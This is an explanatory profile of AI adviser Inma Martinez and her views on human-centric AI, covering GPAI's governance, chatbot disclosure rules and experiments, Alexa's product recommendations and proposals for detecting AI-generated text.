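# Inma Martinez on human-centric and responsible AI

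## Who Inma Martinez is and where her views are recorded

Inma Martinez is a Spanish technology entrepreneur who advises companies and governments on artificial intelligence (AI). In AI policy, she is best known as a former chair of the expert group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which a group of governments started in 2020 to put principles for responsible AI into practice. (In European Union law, GPAI means "general-purpose AI".) Since at least 2018 she has argued, mostly from business experience, that AI should serve the people who live with it. One of her agency biographies lists a doctorate in American literature from the University of Valencia. She and her agencies call her an "AI scientist", a title based on her work in companies.

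### The start-up and its moving links

Martinez worked first in finance, at Goldman Sachs according to *Inma Martinez*, a profile by the speaker agency Thinking Heads. She moved to telecoms (in 1998, according to Thoughtworks' *Inma Martinez*) and became global head of internet services at the British company Cable & Wireless. She then left to found a start-up, which one biography names as Escape Velocity. She describes what it built in *Can We Avoid A Bladerunner Society?* (2018), an interview on the website of Speakers Corner, an agency that promotes her as a speaker.

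The problem was that phones in 1999 had tiny black-and-white screens. Companies selling mobile internet told customers they could load a whole website, such as Yahoo, but people who tried it had to scroll up and down to find the link they wanted. This was a common complaint at the time. Buchanan, Farrant and colleagues (2001), in *Improving Mobile Internet Usability*, also described many mobile internet systems as difficult to use and inflexible.

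Her company's answer was to leave the links alone and change their order. As she described it, the system worked roughly like this:

1. The software observed what each person did on the service, and when.
2. From those observations it learned the person's tastes, including how they shifted with the day. On Mondays, the team discovered, people just wanted to read silly things.
3. When someone logged in, the software guessed what they wanted at that moment. Her example of the question it had to answer is why this person is opening this app at ten o'clock on a Tuesday morning.
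4. It moved the links it judged most relevant to the top, in real time. Nobody had to fill in a profile or tick a box.

A commuter who read football gossip every Monday morning and checked trains every evening would find the gossip first at nine and the trains first at six, without asking for either.

Martinez told Speakers Corner that this type of AI "is known today as a neural network", meaning a model that learns by adjusting many weighted connections between simple units. The phrasing is strange, since researchers had already used the name for decades by 2000. The behaviour she describes also doesn't show which technique her team used, because a much simpler program that counted each user's clicks by hour and sorted the links accordingly would look about the same to a user.

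She also called it the first AI platform to personalise mobile data services one-to-one. Speakers Academy's *Inma Martinez*, another agency profile, repeats the claim in slightly different form and adds that she worked with teams at Cambridge University and Trinity College Dublin. At least one close rival, ChangingWorlds, sold European phone operators a product that learned users' preferences and rearranged the operator's menus to suit them. Its developers wrote in ERCIM News, a research magazine, that the product could halve the time people took to reach content, and they too said they had "pioneered" the approach. Martinez's system may well have come first, but the only support for the claim seems to be her word and her agencies'.

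This experience matters more than the priority dispute because it probably explains her starting point. She had seen software become useful by observing its users, and she seems bothered when the same technique serves someone else's interests. In the 2018 interview she complained that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, suggests Amazon's batteries when someone asks for batteries.

After the start-up, Martinez worked in consulting and teaching and held a series of advisory posts. According to Thoughtworks, she has advised the European Union on technology since 2001. The agency Champions Speakers lists a post with the British trade agency UK Trade & Investment from 2010, guest lecturing at Imperial College's business school from 2017, a seat on the AI advisory council of Spain's economy ministry from 2020, and the directorship of a master's degree in AI at Loyola University in Spain from 2022.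 In 2018 she mentioned a monthly group on AI regulation at the House of Lords.

### How GPAI worked

France and Canada announced GPAI in 2019. It started a year later with fifteen founding members (fourteen countries and the European Union), and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, hosted its secretariat. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), membership created no binding legal obligations, national defence was outside its scope, and the partnership was to apply existing principles rather than write new ones. It produced projects, reports and advice.

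Governments made the decisions through the Ministerial Council, which met once a year, and the Executive Council, where officials met three times a year. Specialists served in a separate body, the Multistakeholder Expert Group (the Expert Group), unpaid and as individuals, for three-year terms. Each member government could nominate up to three experts, and others could nominate themselves. By late 2023 the group had 150 experts. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) reports that 56% came from science, 21% from industry, 8% from civil society and 2% from trade unions.

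The experts worked in four groups. A centre in Montreal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and a centre in Paris supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*.

A Steering Committee sat between governments and experts, with six seats for each side. Martinez co-chaired it as chair of the Expert Group, alongside the government then chairing the council. The committee drew up the yearly work plan, but her authority was limited because the Executive Council had to approve that plan and the Ministerial Council approved the themes.

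The agreement that kept GPAI's secretariat at the OECD was due to expire in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed. Members secured six more months and set up a working group, which proposed either keeping GPAI as it was with a secretariat elsewhere or merging it with the OECD's own AI work under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the merger in March 2024. GPAI (2024) set out the details in a concept note that the Executive Council approved on 26 June, and the OECD (2024) announced the merged partnership of 44 members at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

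The merged partnership kept a ministerial council and added a plenary, which meets at least twice a year and does most of the governing. The change was bigger for the experts, because the plan merged the Expert Group and the OECD's own network of AI specialists into one "expert community". That community now has more than 500 people, according to OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, and the partnership's membership has grown to 46 countries and the European Union.

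### When Martinez was chair

Martinez joined GPAI's innovation and commercialisation group in March 2021, according to Gordon Poole's *Inma Martinez*, another agency profile. In her foreword to the 2023 annual report, she calls herself a "Member-Nominated Expert", which means a government nominated her. It was most likely Spain's, since she was already advising the country's economy ministry, but the foreword does not name the country, and nominees did not have to be nationals of the country that nominated them.

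Martinez became chair around the end of 2022. Her predecessor's farewell letter, written after two years in the post, appears in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*. By January 2023 Martinez was convening the working groups' co-chairs to plan a response to ChatGPT. In late 2023 the experts confirmed her by acclamation for one more year.

The end of her chairmanship is harder to date, because GPAI seems never to have announced it. The best evidence is the merger plan, which gave seats on the new Steering Group to the working groups' co-chairs and the support centres but included no post for a chair of all the experts. When ministers met in Belgrade on 4 December 2024, the heads of the three support centres (Tokyo had by then joined Montreal and Paris) reported on the experts' activities (GPAI, 2025). A year earlier, Martinez would have been a natural choice to give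 that report. Her chairmanship probably ended with the Expert Group itself in the summer of 2024, or at the latest when her second one-year term ran out that winter.

Speaker agencies' biographies of Martinez are out of date. At the end of November 2026, Premium Speakers' *Inma Martinez* still said she was "currently" serving as chair, and so does Speakers Associates' *Inma Martinez* (2026), which is labelled a 2026 biography. Even without the merger, she could not still be chair, because the old rules let a chair be re-elected only twice, for a total of three one-year terms, and three terms from late 2022 would have ended in late 2025. PostTrade 360°'s *Inma Martinez* (2025), published by the organisers of a Stockholm finance conference, puts the chairmanship in the past tense and gives her current role as leading GPAI work on data governance.

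Premium Speakers also reports that in 2026 she joined a "Scientific and Technology Exchange Council" at the World Trade Organization (WTO), attached to its hub for digital trade and frontier technology. The hub exists, since *Advisory Group Artificial Intelligence*, a membership list from the United Nations regional commission ESCAP, includes a WTO counsellor under the hub's name. But the WTO does not appear to have published anything that names Martinez or this council. The appointment may be real, but for now the claim depends on Premium Speakers, an agency that also gets her GPAI post wrong.

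### Human-centric, responsible and trustworthy AI

People in AI policy often use terms such as "human-centric" and "responsible" AI loosely. The closest to an official definition is in the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI and updated in 2024. GPAI's terms of reference reprint the 2019 wording, and every GPAI expert had to commit to its values.

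Trustworthy AI is AI that meets stated standards. The OECD has five, and some are more concrete than their titles:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by extending what people can do and by reducing inequality.
- **Human-centred values and fairness.** Those who build and run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values throughout a system's life.
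- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should get enough information to challenge the outcome.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** A system should work properly under foreseeable misuse as well as in normal use.
- **Accountability.** The people and organisations behind a system answer for it, each according to their role.

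Human-centric AI is AI designed around the needs, rights and well-being of the people it affects. The second OECD principle comes closest to this, asking for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", meaning that a person can still decide. Responsible AI means building and using AI so that somebody anticipates the harms and somebody answers for them. The OECD text addresses this through a duty to manage risk at each phase of a system's life and through the principle on accountability.

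The start-up's link-sorting system is a decent test of how much these ideas can differ. It was plainly built around the user's needs, and it spared people a lot of scrolling. Its transparency is harder to judge. Martinez counts it as a merit that nobody had to tick any boxes, and she does not mention whether users knew that software was watching them. It would be unfair to hold a product from 2000 to a standard from 2019. Still, "human-centric" is used both for fitting a service closely to a person and for leaving that person decisions to make, and a service can do the first without doing much of the second.

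### Interviews, forewords and promotion

Martinez has written two books, neither about responsible AI. GPAI's *Inma Martinez*, a profile from her time as chair, lists one on the space industry (2019) and one on the car industry (2021). Signed essays by her on AI ethics, in Spanish or English, either do not exist or are hard to find, so her views are recorded mostly in things she said aloud.

The interviews are the best source for what she thinks. Besides the 2018 interview, she gave one to *IESE Insight*, a business school's magazine, in which she is blunt about how little some governments understand AI. BCC Speakers reposted it in *Inma Martínez*. Speakers Corner has a filmed conversation from March 2021 that touches on ethical responsibilities, *Technology Entrepreneur Inma Martinez In Conversation with Nick Gold* (2021), and a video from November 2023, *Inma Martinez at the Knowledge Guild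 Future People and AI* (2023). These are her own words, but several come from firms with an interest in booking her, and such interviewers rarely push back.

Martinez's foreword to the 2023 annual report is her most substantial signed text on AI policy. She wrote it while she was chair, and it switches between "I" and "we", so in parts she is defending her organisation to the governments that paid for it.

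The rest of that report is joint work, as are the publications of the SAFE project on generative AI, which she later co-led. GPAI's rules required every project lead to approve a working group's output, so her name on such a document is good evidence that she accepted it but weak evidence that she wrote any particular sentence. The annual report includes a disclaimer attributing its opinions to the 150 experts involved.

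Agency and event biographies are promotional, and they are more useful for dates and job titles than for achievements. Even the titles are sometimes wrong. Abnormal AI's *Inma Martinez*, a security company's speaker page, lists her as chair of the GPAI Steering Committee, which she co-chaired. GPAI's own profile of her is much like the agency biographies and probably shares a source with them.

Her public record also becomes sparser over time. Her only talk with a firm 2025 date seems to be "New vs old: the art of clever AI adoption", given in Stockholm on 3 September. It covered where AI is useful in processing securities trades and how to fit it in with older computer systems.

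## Her interviews on AI for customers and workers

### Machines that pass for people

In her 2018 interview with Speakers Corner, Martinez called herself a scientist who "fights for robots to not look like humans" or sound exactly like them. Automated phone agents bothered her most. She said their voices had become so good that callers had "no suspicion" they were talking to machines, and that "you have the right to know". Her reason was that unless people work towards a world where humans prevail, everyone will end up "feeling very alienated".

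She conflated two demands here. One is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and the other is not to build near-perfect human voices or human-looking robots at all. A phone agent that opens with "I am an AI system" and then chats in a flawless human voice meets the first demand but not the second. A right to know justifies only the first. Her argument for the second depends on her point about alienation, which she made in one sentence without evidence, and she didn't say how human a voice may sound.

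Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and an amending law postponed only some of its duties, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). The only delay mentioned in the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) was for marking and detecting AI-made content from older systems, and it ended on 2 December.

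The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a good idea of what this means for the phone agents she complained about:

- A voice system should state aloud at the start that it is AI. A distinctive tone is not enough by itself.
- A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and neither does a vague word such as "assistant".
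- The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks.
- Providers can skip disclosure where the machine is obvious, but only if there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. A human-sounding voice counts against the exception.
- Humanoid robots and robotic pets fall under the same duty.

The guidelines are not binding. The duty exempts systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, and it doesn't cover a human agent who uses AI to help write replies. Still, this is close to what Martinez wanted on disclosure. Article 50 doesn't restrict imitation, which also concerned her. A realistic voice makes disclosure more necessary, but a company that has disclosed its use of AI can keep making the voice more human.

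Does the limit on imitation matter once people know? Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran a field experiment that happens to separate her two demands. YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, uses a voice chatbot to phone drivers about jobs. The researchers randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to one of six versions of the call. In the ordinary version the bot introduced itself as the company's dispatcher. Other versions added a disclosure at the start, interjections such as "well" and "mm-hmm", or fillers such as "so, um", separately or together. Xu and colleagues give the full results in an online appendix. These are the differences from the ordinary call, in percentage points:

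| What the researchers added | Drivers who responded | Drivers who showed interest in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Telling drivers they were talking to a machine put them off, but human-sounding speech cancelled that loss. Drivers who heard both the disclosure and the human-sounding speech showed more interest in the load than those who got the ordinary call. Xu and colleagues also found that drivers gave more information to the human-sounding bot. This is decent support for limiting imitation, because drivers still responded to the human-sounding speech when they knew it came from a machine.

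There are two reasons to be careful. The disclosure was weak, because the Chinese phrase literally means "intelligent customer service" and the bot called itself the dispatcher a moment later. A plain statement of the kind the Commission wants might have lost more responses. It's also unclear whether the human-sounding speech harmed the drivers, since the calls offered them paid work.

Disclosure had a much larger negative effect in a sales setting. Luo, Tong and colleagues, in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers, but disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers would hardly have reacted like that if most had already guessed they were talking to a machine, so Martinez was probably right about the voices of the time,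 at least for short scripted calls. The result also explains why companies are unlikely to disclose voluntarily. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, but Article 50 rules that out.

Her claim that famous figures back her is much weaker. She told Speakers Corner that she and other scientists had the support of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Steve Wozniak, "who all want this". She most likely had in mind an open letter from July 2015, since all three signed it, but that letter called for a ban on offensive weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Hawking and Musk also signed an earlier letter asking for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. PACE Today reported that both men endorsed the Asilomar principles, a set of 23 guidelines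 for AI research. None of these texts includes a requirement that machines identify themselves or a limit on how human they may look. The three men were plainly worried about AI, but the texts don't show that they endorsed her position on voices.

### Alexa and the batteries

Martinez's complaint that Alexa offers Amazon's own batteries to people who ask for batteries is about who sets a system's goal. In theory, she said, Alexa should soon be able to guess what people want. But Amazon had set the algorithms to sell more of its own products, so customers got "what Amazon wants to give to you". On this view, better technology would not remove the obstacle, because it was commercial. She looked to regulation and to companies deciding to offer "a truthful user experience".

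FoodNavigator-USA's *Bernstein explores the Amazon effect on US food retail* (2017), which reports an analysis by the investment firm Bernstein, had already used the example six months earlier, in the heading "Alexa, I need batteries!" The analysts explained that voice matters so much because a website can show forty packs of batteries, but nobody wants to listen to a list of forty. A voice assistant therefore offers one or two, and whoever chooses which ones has nearly made the sale.

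There was some evidence for the bias when she spoke. The consultancy Bain tested Alexa in October 2017, according to a press article that Low (2018) reposted. In categories where Amazon had a private brand, Alexa recommended it 17% of the time, although such products made up only 2% of the volume sold. That's a big tilt, but Alexa still recommended another company's product about five times in six, so her flat statement that Alexa suggests Amazon's goods was too strong as a general rule. Share of sales is also a rough benchmark, because a cheap, well-reviewed store brand might deserve recommending more often than people buy it.

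A later audit, *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (2022), used Amazon's own desktop search as the benchmark. In about 68% of 1,000 queries, the desktop results ranked at least one product as more relevant than the one Alexa chose. The researchers then surveyed people about 30 queries where Alexa's choice differed from the top desktop result, and participants preferred the desktop result in about 73% of cases. So Alexa often failed to offer the best match by Amazon's own standard. These figures don't show whether Amazon's brands benefited.

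Regulators have pursued Amazon over related conduct but do not appear to have ruled on Alexa's suggestions. In December 2022 the European Commission accepted binding commitments from Amazon on how it chooses the featured offer on a product page, without finding that the company had broken the law. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging among other things that it biases search results towards its own products. The EU's Digital Markets Act now bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. This suggests that Martinez identified a real problem early, but it helps less in deciding whether she was right about Alexa in particular.

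Her argument matters more for the shopping assistants of 2026, which people ask for advice as well as products. In May 2026 Amazon renamed its shopping assistant, Rufus, "Alexa for Shopping". Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* describes a study of 12,810 of the assistant's recommendations, which the vendor Autopilotbrand.com collected that May and June. About 64% of the picks fell outside the top ten unpaid search results, and 41% did not appear on the visible results page. Only 14% had a sponsored listing on that page.

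The low share of sponsored products is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that advertisers weren't simply buying the recommendations. But the vendor sells services for getting products recommended by AI, the data came from a single US account, and the published figures omit the share of Amazon's own brands, which would test Martinez's complaint. Amazon has also begun putting ads inside the assistant.

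The study shows why it is hard to measure bias this way. The 2022 audit treated a departure from search rankings as a sign that Alexa was serving people badly, while Marketplace Pulse treats a similar departure as a sign that the assistant has stopped copying the search page. Either could be right, because an assistant may skip the top result for a product that suits the buyer better or for one that earns its owner more, and the ranking alone doesn't show which. A better test would compare the assistant's picks with what informed buyers choose for themselves, then check whether the errors lean towards products that make Amazon more money.

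The problem gets worse when an agent also makes the purchase. Suppose one pack of batteries suits the buyer slightly better and another earns the agent's owner an extra pound. A shopper looking at a screen can compare the two, but a shopper who has told an agent to keep the house stocked may never see the one the agent didn't buy.

The European Commission's guidelines deal with part of this. Under them, an AI agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table therefore has to name the customer it is booking for. It's not obvious how this would help in Martinez's battery example, where the assistant is nominally the shopper's but in practice works partly for Amazon. The duty also doesn't cover ordinary recommender systems. A stronger version of her demand would require agents to tell their own users who pays for, or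 profits from, a recommendation.

Martinez expected the press to do much of the disciplining of companies. She predicted that the media would "track down who is doing funny, dodgy things", that people would become better informed, and that some companies' brands would suffer. This was a natural expectation, since the interview appeared in the same month as the revelations about Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data.

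She was right that journalists would investigate, as The Markup did in *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its Brands in Search Results* (2021). But the findings cast doubt on the rest of her prediction, because shoppers can't punish a company for favouring products they don't know it owns. Only 23% of the Amazon-owned products in the sample carried the "Amazon brand" label that the company said it used, and nearly nine in ten US adults surveyed could not identify Amazon's best-selling private brands.

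The survey was part of the investigation, so it can't show whether public knowledge improved afterwards. There is little sign that Amazon lost business. Sellers paid $68.62 billion for advertising on Amazon search in 2025, by Marketplace Pulse's count, and they would not pay that much to reach shoppers who had left. Martinez partly conceded the weakness when she said that companies may have been behaving unfairly for five years by the time anyone finds out. Press exposure probably does more by giving regulators something to act on than by changing where people shop.

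### More creative, less tedious jobs

Martinez was optimistic about AI's effect on work. She told DataIQ, a British site for the data industry, that AI would make people's jobs "less mechanical and tedious and more creative and human". The interview is undated but most likely from 2018, give or take a year. It refers to a change made in 2017 at Deep Science Ventures, the start-up accelerator where she mentored teams, a role she also held when she spoke to Speakers Corner in March 2018. It doesn't mention GPAI, which she joined in 2021.

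She based her reasoning on the teams she worked with. She described machine learning as trial and error, in which a team picks a method for grouping its data, finds that the result isn't what it expected, and has to try another. People who think laterally are good at this, and in her experience start-ups with mixed skills did best. She wanted more people from psychology, anthropology, ergonomics and design, because they help make sense of data. She also saw room for self-taught people, and thought women in particular had "a fantastic moment in time" to learn the skills.

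This is a reasonable account of what it takes to build AI, but it is weak evidence about everyone else's work, because postdoctoral scientists founding companies already have unusually creative jobs. If software takes over the tedious half of a payroll clerk's job, the clerk might get more interesting work, or the employer might need half as many clerks. Martinez knew about this risk. In the 2018 interview she said she worked to make sure AI was "not to steal jobs from humans", which implies that people have to work for the good outcome, but she presented that outcome to DataIQ as what AI is "actually going to" do.

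In the sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, undisclosed chatbots were as effective as proficient workers and four times as effective as inexperienced ones. This is a problem for the more confident version of Martinez's prediction. An employer who acted on that result would keep the experienced staff and stop recruiting beginners, including the self-taught newcomers she was encouraging. Her prediction could then come true for existing staff while the overall effect on workers was bad. One experiment with scripted sales calls can't show how many employers have done this, or whether the same gap between experts and beginners exists in other jobs.

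In 2022 she gave banks more practical advice on taking the drudgery out of work. Informa Connect's *Digital Pioneer Inma Martinez on a human-centered approach to AI-driven services* (2022) summarises a conversation that March at FinovateEurope, a financial technology conference. She told banks to begin with the needs of the person using the service. She also told them to manage their data better and open it to everyone in the organisation who might need it, so that staff wouldn't have to retrieve it from a central store or go through a data department each time.

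This is sensible advice on efficiency, since a bank employee who can see a customer's whole history will often help that customer faster. But the summary leaves out whether the customer has agreed. Payment records can reveal an illness, a religion or a failing marriage, and "may need" is a loose standard for deciding who gets to see them. A fraud team has a good reason to see that someone pays a clinic every week, but the customer would probably object to a team using that information to sell insurance. EU data protection law already limits how far a bank can reuse personal data for a new purpose. The article is only a few paragraphs long, so Martinez may have covered consent in the conversation itself. Still, the omission would fit with her description of her start-up, in which she also said little about users' control over their data.

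## The response to generative AI in 2023

In two undated interviews, Martinez gave different reasons why oversight lags behind AI. In EM360Tech's *Board member and AI pioneer Inmaculada Martinez talks shifting cultural narratives*, she said private companies can hire "super-talented people", so they deploy technology "way before regulators understand whether it's good or bad". In the *IESE Insight* interview that BCC Speakers reposted, she said officials misunderstand AI. Some seem to have read a McKinsey report in the lift on the way to the meeting, she said, while others treat AI as "just another piece of software". She objected that AI is 60 years old, continuously evolving and "alive".

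She seems to use "alive" to mean only that AI keeps changing. In May 2023 she again called it "a living thing" and concluded that GPAI had to react swiftly to the market. The change matters in practice because an accounting program will do next year roughly what it did when somebody approved it, but a chatbot may get a new model, access to the web and millions of people using it for purposes nobody tested. "Alive" is imprecise, though, because a finished model rarely changes by itself; a company decides to change it and can be held responsible for that decision.

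Experts can brief officials who misunderstand AI, and GPAI was well placed to do that. But even well-briefed regulators will act late if companies are allowed to release AI systems before explaining them, so preventing that delay probably requires a legal duty that applies before release. Most of what Martinez organised in 2023 was expert briefing.

### From the town hall to Kyoto

After ChatGPT appeared, GPAI's American members asked Martinez for a quick analysis of how generative AI would add to existing problems. She proposed a town hall, a format she took from start-ups, in which staff of any rank can raise problems. On 15 May 2023, experts gave presentations and governments could ask them anything. Governments asked about copyright, personal data, liability at each stage of a system's life, and ways of telling AI content from human work, according to GPAI's annual report. The experts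 recommended giving more scientists and developers the resources to build AI, so that not all AI would be commercial. This would partly address the talent gap Martinez described to EM360Tech, but it is expensive and GPAI had little money.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Hiroshima four days later and launched the Hiroshima Process, their work on rules for advanced AI. They asked GPAI and the OECD to support it. The annual report introduces this request with the words "Following this initiative", which suggests that the town hall prompted it, though four days is very little time to influence a summit. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who co-chaired GPAI's Steering Committee with Martinez, later said that Japan had put AI on the G7 agenda as part of its presidency.

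On 25 and 26 September, officials and experts met in Montreal for what GPAI called an innovation workshop. They worked in mixed teams on two tracks, governing generative AI and limiting its effects. The organisers dropped a third track, on climate change, because too few people wanted it. Martinez said the aim was to check whether everyone meant the same thing by "risk", and whether European and American governments would rank the dangers the same way.

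She presented the results on 9 October in Kyoto, at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI*, she said that when the experts compared their projects with the G7's concerns, "we were already working on absolutely all of the points". In her letter in the November annual report, she wrote more modestly that GPAI already had projects on "some of" the ten concerns, and that 18 solutions to them were now in the pipeline.

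GPAI also counted eighteen projects for the whole of 2023. The experts appear to have matched their entire portfolio to the G7's list, although the two figures could agree by chance. Some projects fitted well, but such matching is weak evidence of a response to generative AI because most of the work would have gone ahead anyway.

### The harms in her letter

In the same letter Martinez divided AI in two. "Traditional" AI had continued to bring progress, while "advanced AI" had "exponentially increased" the technology's negative effects. She named five harms without giving examples, so most of the illustrations here are only guesses at what she had in mind:

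- **Algorithmic inequality.** A lender's software might offer worse terms to people from poor districts, which then stay poor.
- **Bias.** Abhishek Singh, an Indian official on the Kyoto panel, gave the standard example of models that treat engineers as men and teachers as women.
- **Neglect of other cultures' values.** A chatbot that learned mostly from American text may give American advice about family duties to someone in Senegal.
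- **Misinformation "at super-scale".** One person can now produce thousands of different false posts in an afternoon.
- **Damage to young people's mental health.** She placed this harm on social platforms and called it continuous.

The list doesn't fit her division between traditional and generative AI very well. Only the misinformation depends mainly on generative AI. Worries about teenagers on social platforms began with feeds that track what people look at and show them more of it. By her division, those feeds are traditional AI, and they are fairly similar to the link-sorting software her start-up built. Generative AI may well make all five problems worse, but she offers no evidence for this in the letter.

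One remedy, telling AI content from human content, helps with misinformation but does little about a biased loan decision or a feed that makes teenagers miserable by showing them real photographs.

### Safe on arrival

In Kyoto, Martinez argued that AI was turning into a product and a service, and that "human centricity by design" had to come with it. She credited a colleague she didn't name with the view that AI should reach people "in a state that is already safe".

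This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as is normal for cars and medicines. It's an attractive principle, but she gave no test for it. A car maker knows roughly what people will do with a car, while the developer of a general chatbot doesn't know whether the next user wants a recipe or advice about chest pain. The principle also fits poorly with her claim that AI is alive. If the technology keeps changing, the developer's duty has to continue after release.

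She also said that governments had told GPAI to find "real actionable solutions that go beyond policy". One of her examples was a website, then being tested in Singapore, France, Germany and Poland, where small firms could look up AI tools suited to their problems and local suppliers who sold them. Another was a mechanism for detecting AI content, which she called "real tech addressing a technological problem" and "not a policy".

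In *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) called for a law but did not build a detector. The paper came from GPAI's work on social media, and its 16 authors include the prominent AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, but not Martinez. She promoted the proposal as chair, and it addresses the speed problem better than anything else GPAI did that year.

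### A detector for every model

Under the proposed rule, an organisation would have to demonstrate a tool that reliably recognises a new state-of-the-art foundation model's output before releasing the model. It would then have to offer the tool to the public for free. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT.

Knott and colleagues argued that existing disclosure rules miss an important case. A chatbot can display a notice that it is AI, but the notice is lost when a student pastes its essay into a document. A law can require the student to disclose that AI wrote the essay, but the student can ignore it. The teacher therefore needs a way to check that doesn't depend on the student's honesty.

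They found a precedent in OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI published the model in stages between February and November while outside partners studied the risks. Much of the work went into detecting generated text. Classifiers correctly identified about 95% of texts of around 200 words, but accuracy fell as low as 74% for versions of the model tuned to a particular subject. OpenAI dropped staged release for later models.

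In July the group relied partly on a general right to know whether a person or a machine produced something, which is close to what Martinez had said about phone agents in 2018. By October their argument was more pragmatic. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) makes a comparison with food labels, where nobody has a universal right to know what is in food but particular needs justify particular labels. Similarly, a teacher wants to know how much a student has learned, and a patient wants to know whether the doctor checked the advice. This is the better argument because it gives a way to decide when a detector is justified.

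### How detection works and fails

Knott and colleagues describe three methods for detecting AI-generated text. The first looks for statistical patterns in the text and works without the developer's help, but it becomes less effective as models write more like people. The second is a watermark, a hidden pattern that the model adds as it writes. The third is a log in which the company stores everything its model produces, and which the detector searches as a plagiarism checker would.

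A well-known watermark for text, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in January 2023, works roughly like this:

1. Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the previous word together split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. The software nudges the model towards green words. Readers don't notice, because there are usually several good words to choose from.
3. A detector with the key rebuilds the split for each word and counts the greens.

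An unmarked text of T words should contain about T/2 green words, with a standard deviation of √T/2. If a text of 200 words has 140 green words, that is 40 more than expected, or 5.7 standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million texts. Short posts are hard to judge because even with the same share of green words, 14 out of 20, chance alone would produce at least that many in about one text in 17.

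If a paraphrasing tool replaces half of the 200 words, only about a quarter of the original pattern survives, because each replaced word also spoils the check on the word after it. The expected count drops to about 110. An unmarked text would reach that count once in 11 tries, so no school could fairly punish a student on that evidence.

Logs seem to resist paraphrasing better than watermarks, but the company has to keep a copy of everything its model writes, including replies about people's illnesses and divorces. Neither a log nor a watermark is much use against someone who runs an open model on their own computer and removes the relevant code. The group admitted that enforcement would be harder for open models. Their partial answer was that most open models derive from a few prominent ones, whose licences could require later versions to keep the detector working.

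They also did not specify how many mistakes a "reliable" detector may make. If AI wrote 100 of a school's 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 90 of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones would flag 135 students, 45 of them innocent.

If reliable detection requires changing the model, only the developer can provide it, which is the group's main reason for making developers responsible. The argument holds even though the methods are imperfect, since a teacher or a newspaper cannot add a watermark to content that has already been generated.

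By December 2026 the technology for marking AI content had moved from proposals to legal compliance, but it was still not robust. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that in August Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. But Paul Friedl points out in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026) that no available technique can robustly mark every kind of AI content. A lot of ordinary office writing is now written partly by people and partly by AI, and *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) adds that no marking format for such documents works across platforms.

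Friedl also describes a dilemma that counts against the 2023 proposal. The more people can use a detector, the more easily a forger can test a fake against it and adjust the fake until it passes. Knott and colleagues wanted free public access, with limits on how often someone could query the detector. Those limits would slow a casual cheat more than a state-backed disinformation team, which can open many accounts or use an unmarked model.

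### Did governments adopt the idea?

Martinez said in Kyoto that detection mechanisms had been presented in the European Parliament and the US Congress, and that the idea "is being incorporated into the amendments to the AI Act". In her letter, she wrote more broadly that some of the experts' work had entered "Executive Orders and AI directives".

The strong form of the European claim is doubtful because Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, and GPAI's paper is dated July. Under one amendment, generative models should ensure transparency about the fact that AI made the content. In July, Knott and colleagues wrote that this "appears to make reference to" the sort of mechanism they wanted. By October they wrote that Parliament had made "some reference to our proposal", though they still wanted an explicit requirement for a working detector. They may have influenced the text through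 earlier drafts or conversations, and they thank European Commission staff for useful discussions. But China had required providers to mark AI content since 2022, so lawmakers could have got the idea elsewhere.

The final Act came closer to the proposal. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and make this content detectable, as far as technically feasible. According to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the duty now covers older systems as well as new ones, but content already in circulation before August 2026 needs no mark. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers who ignore the duty risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

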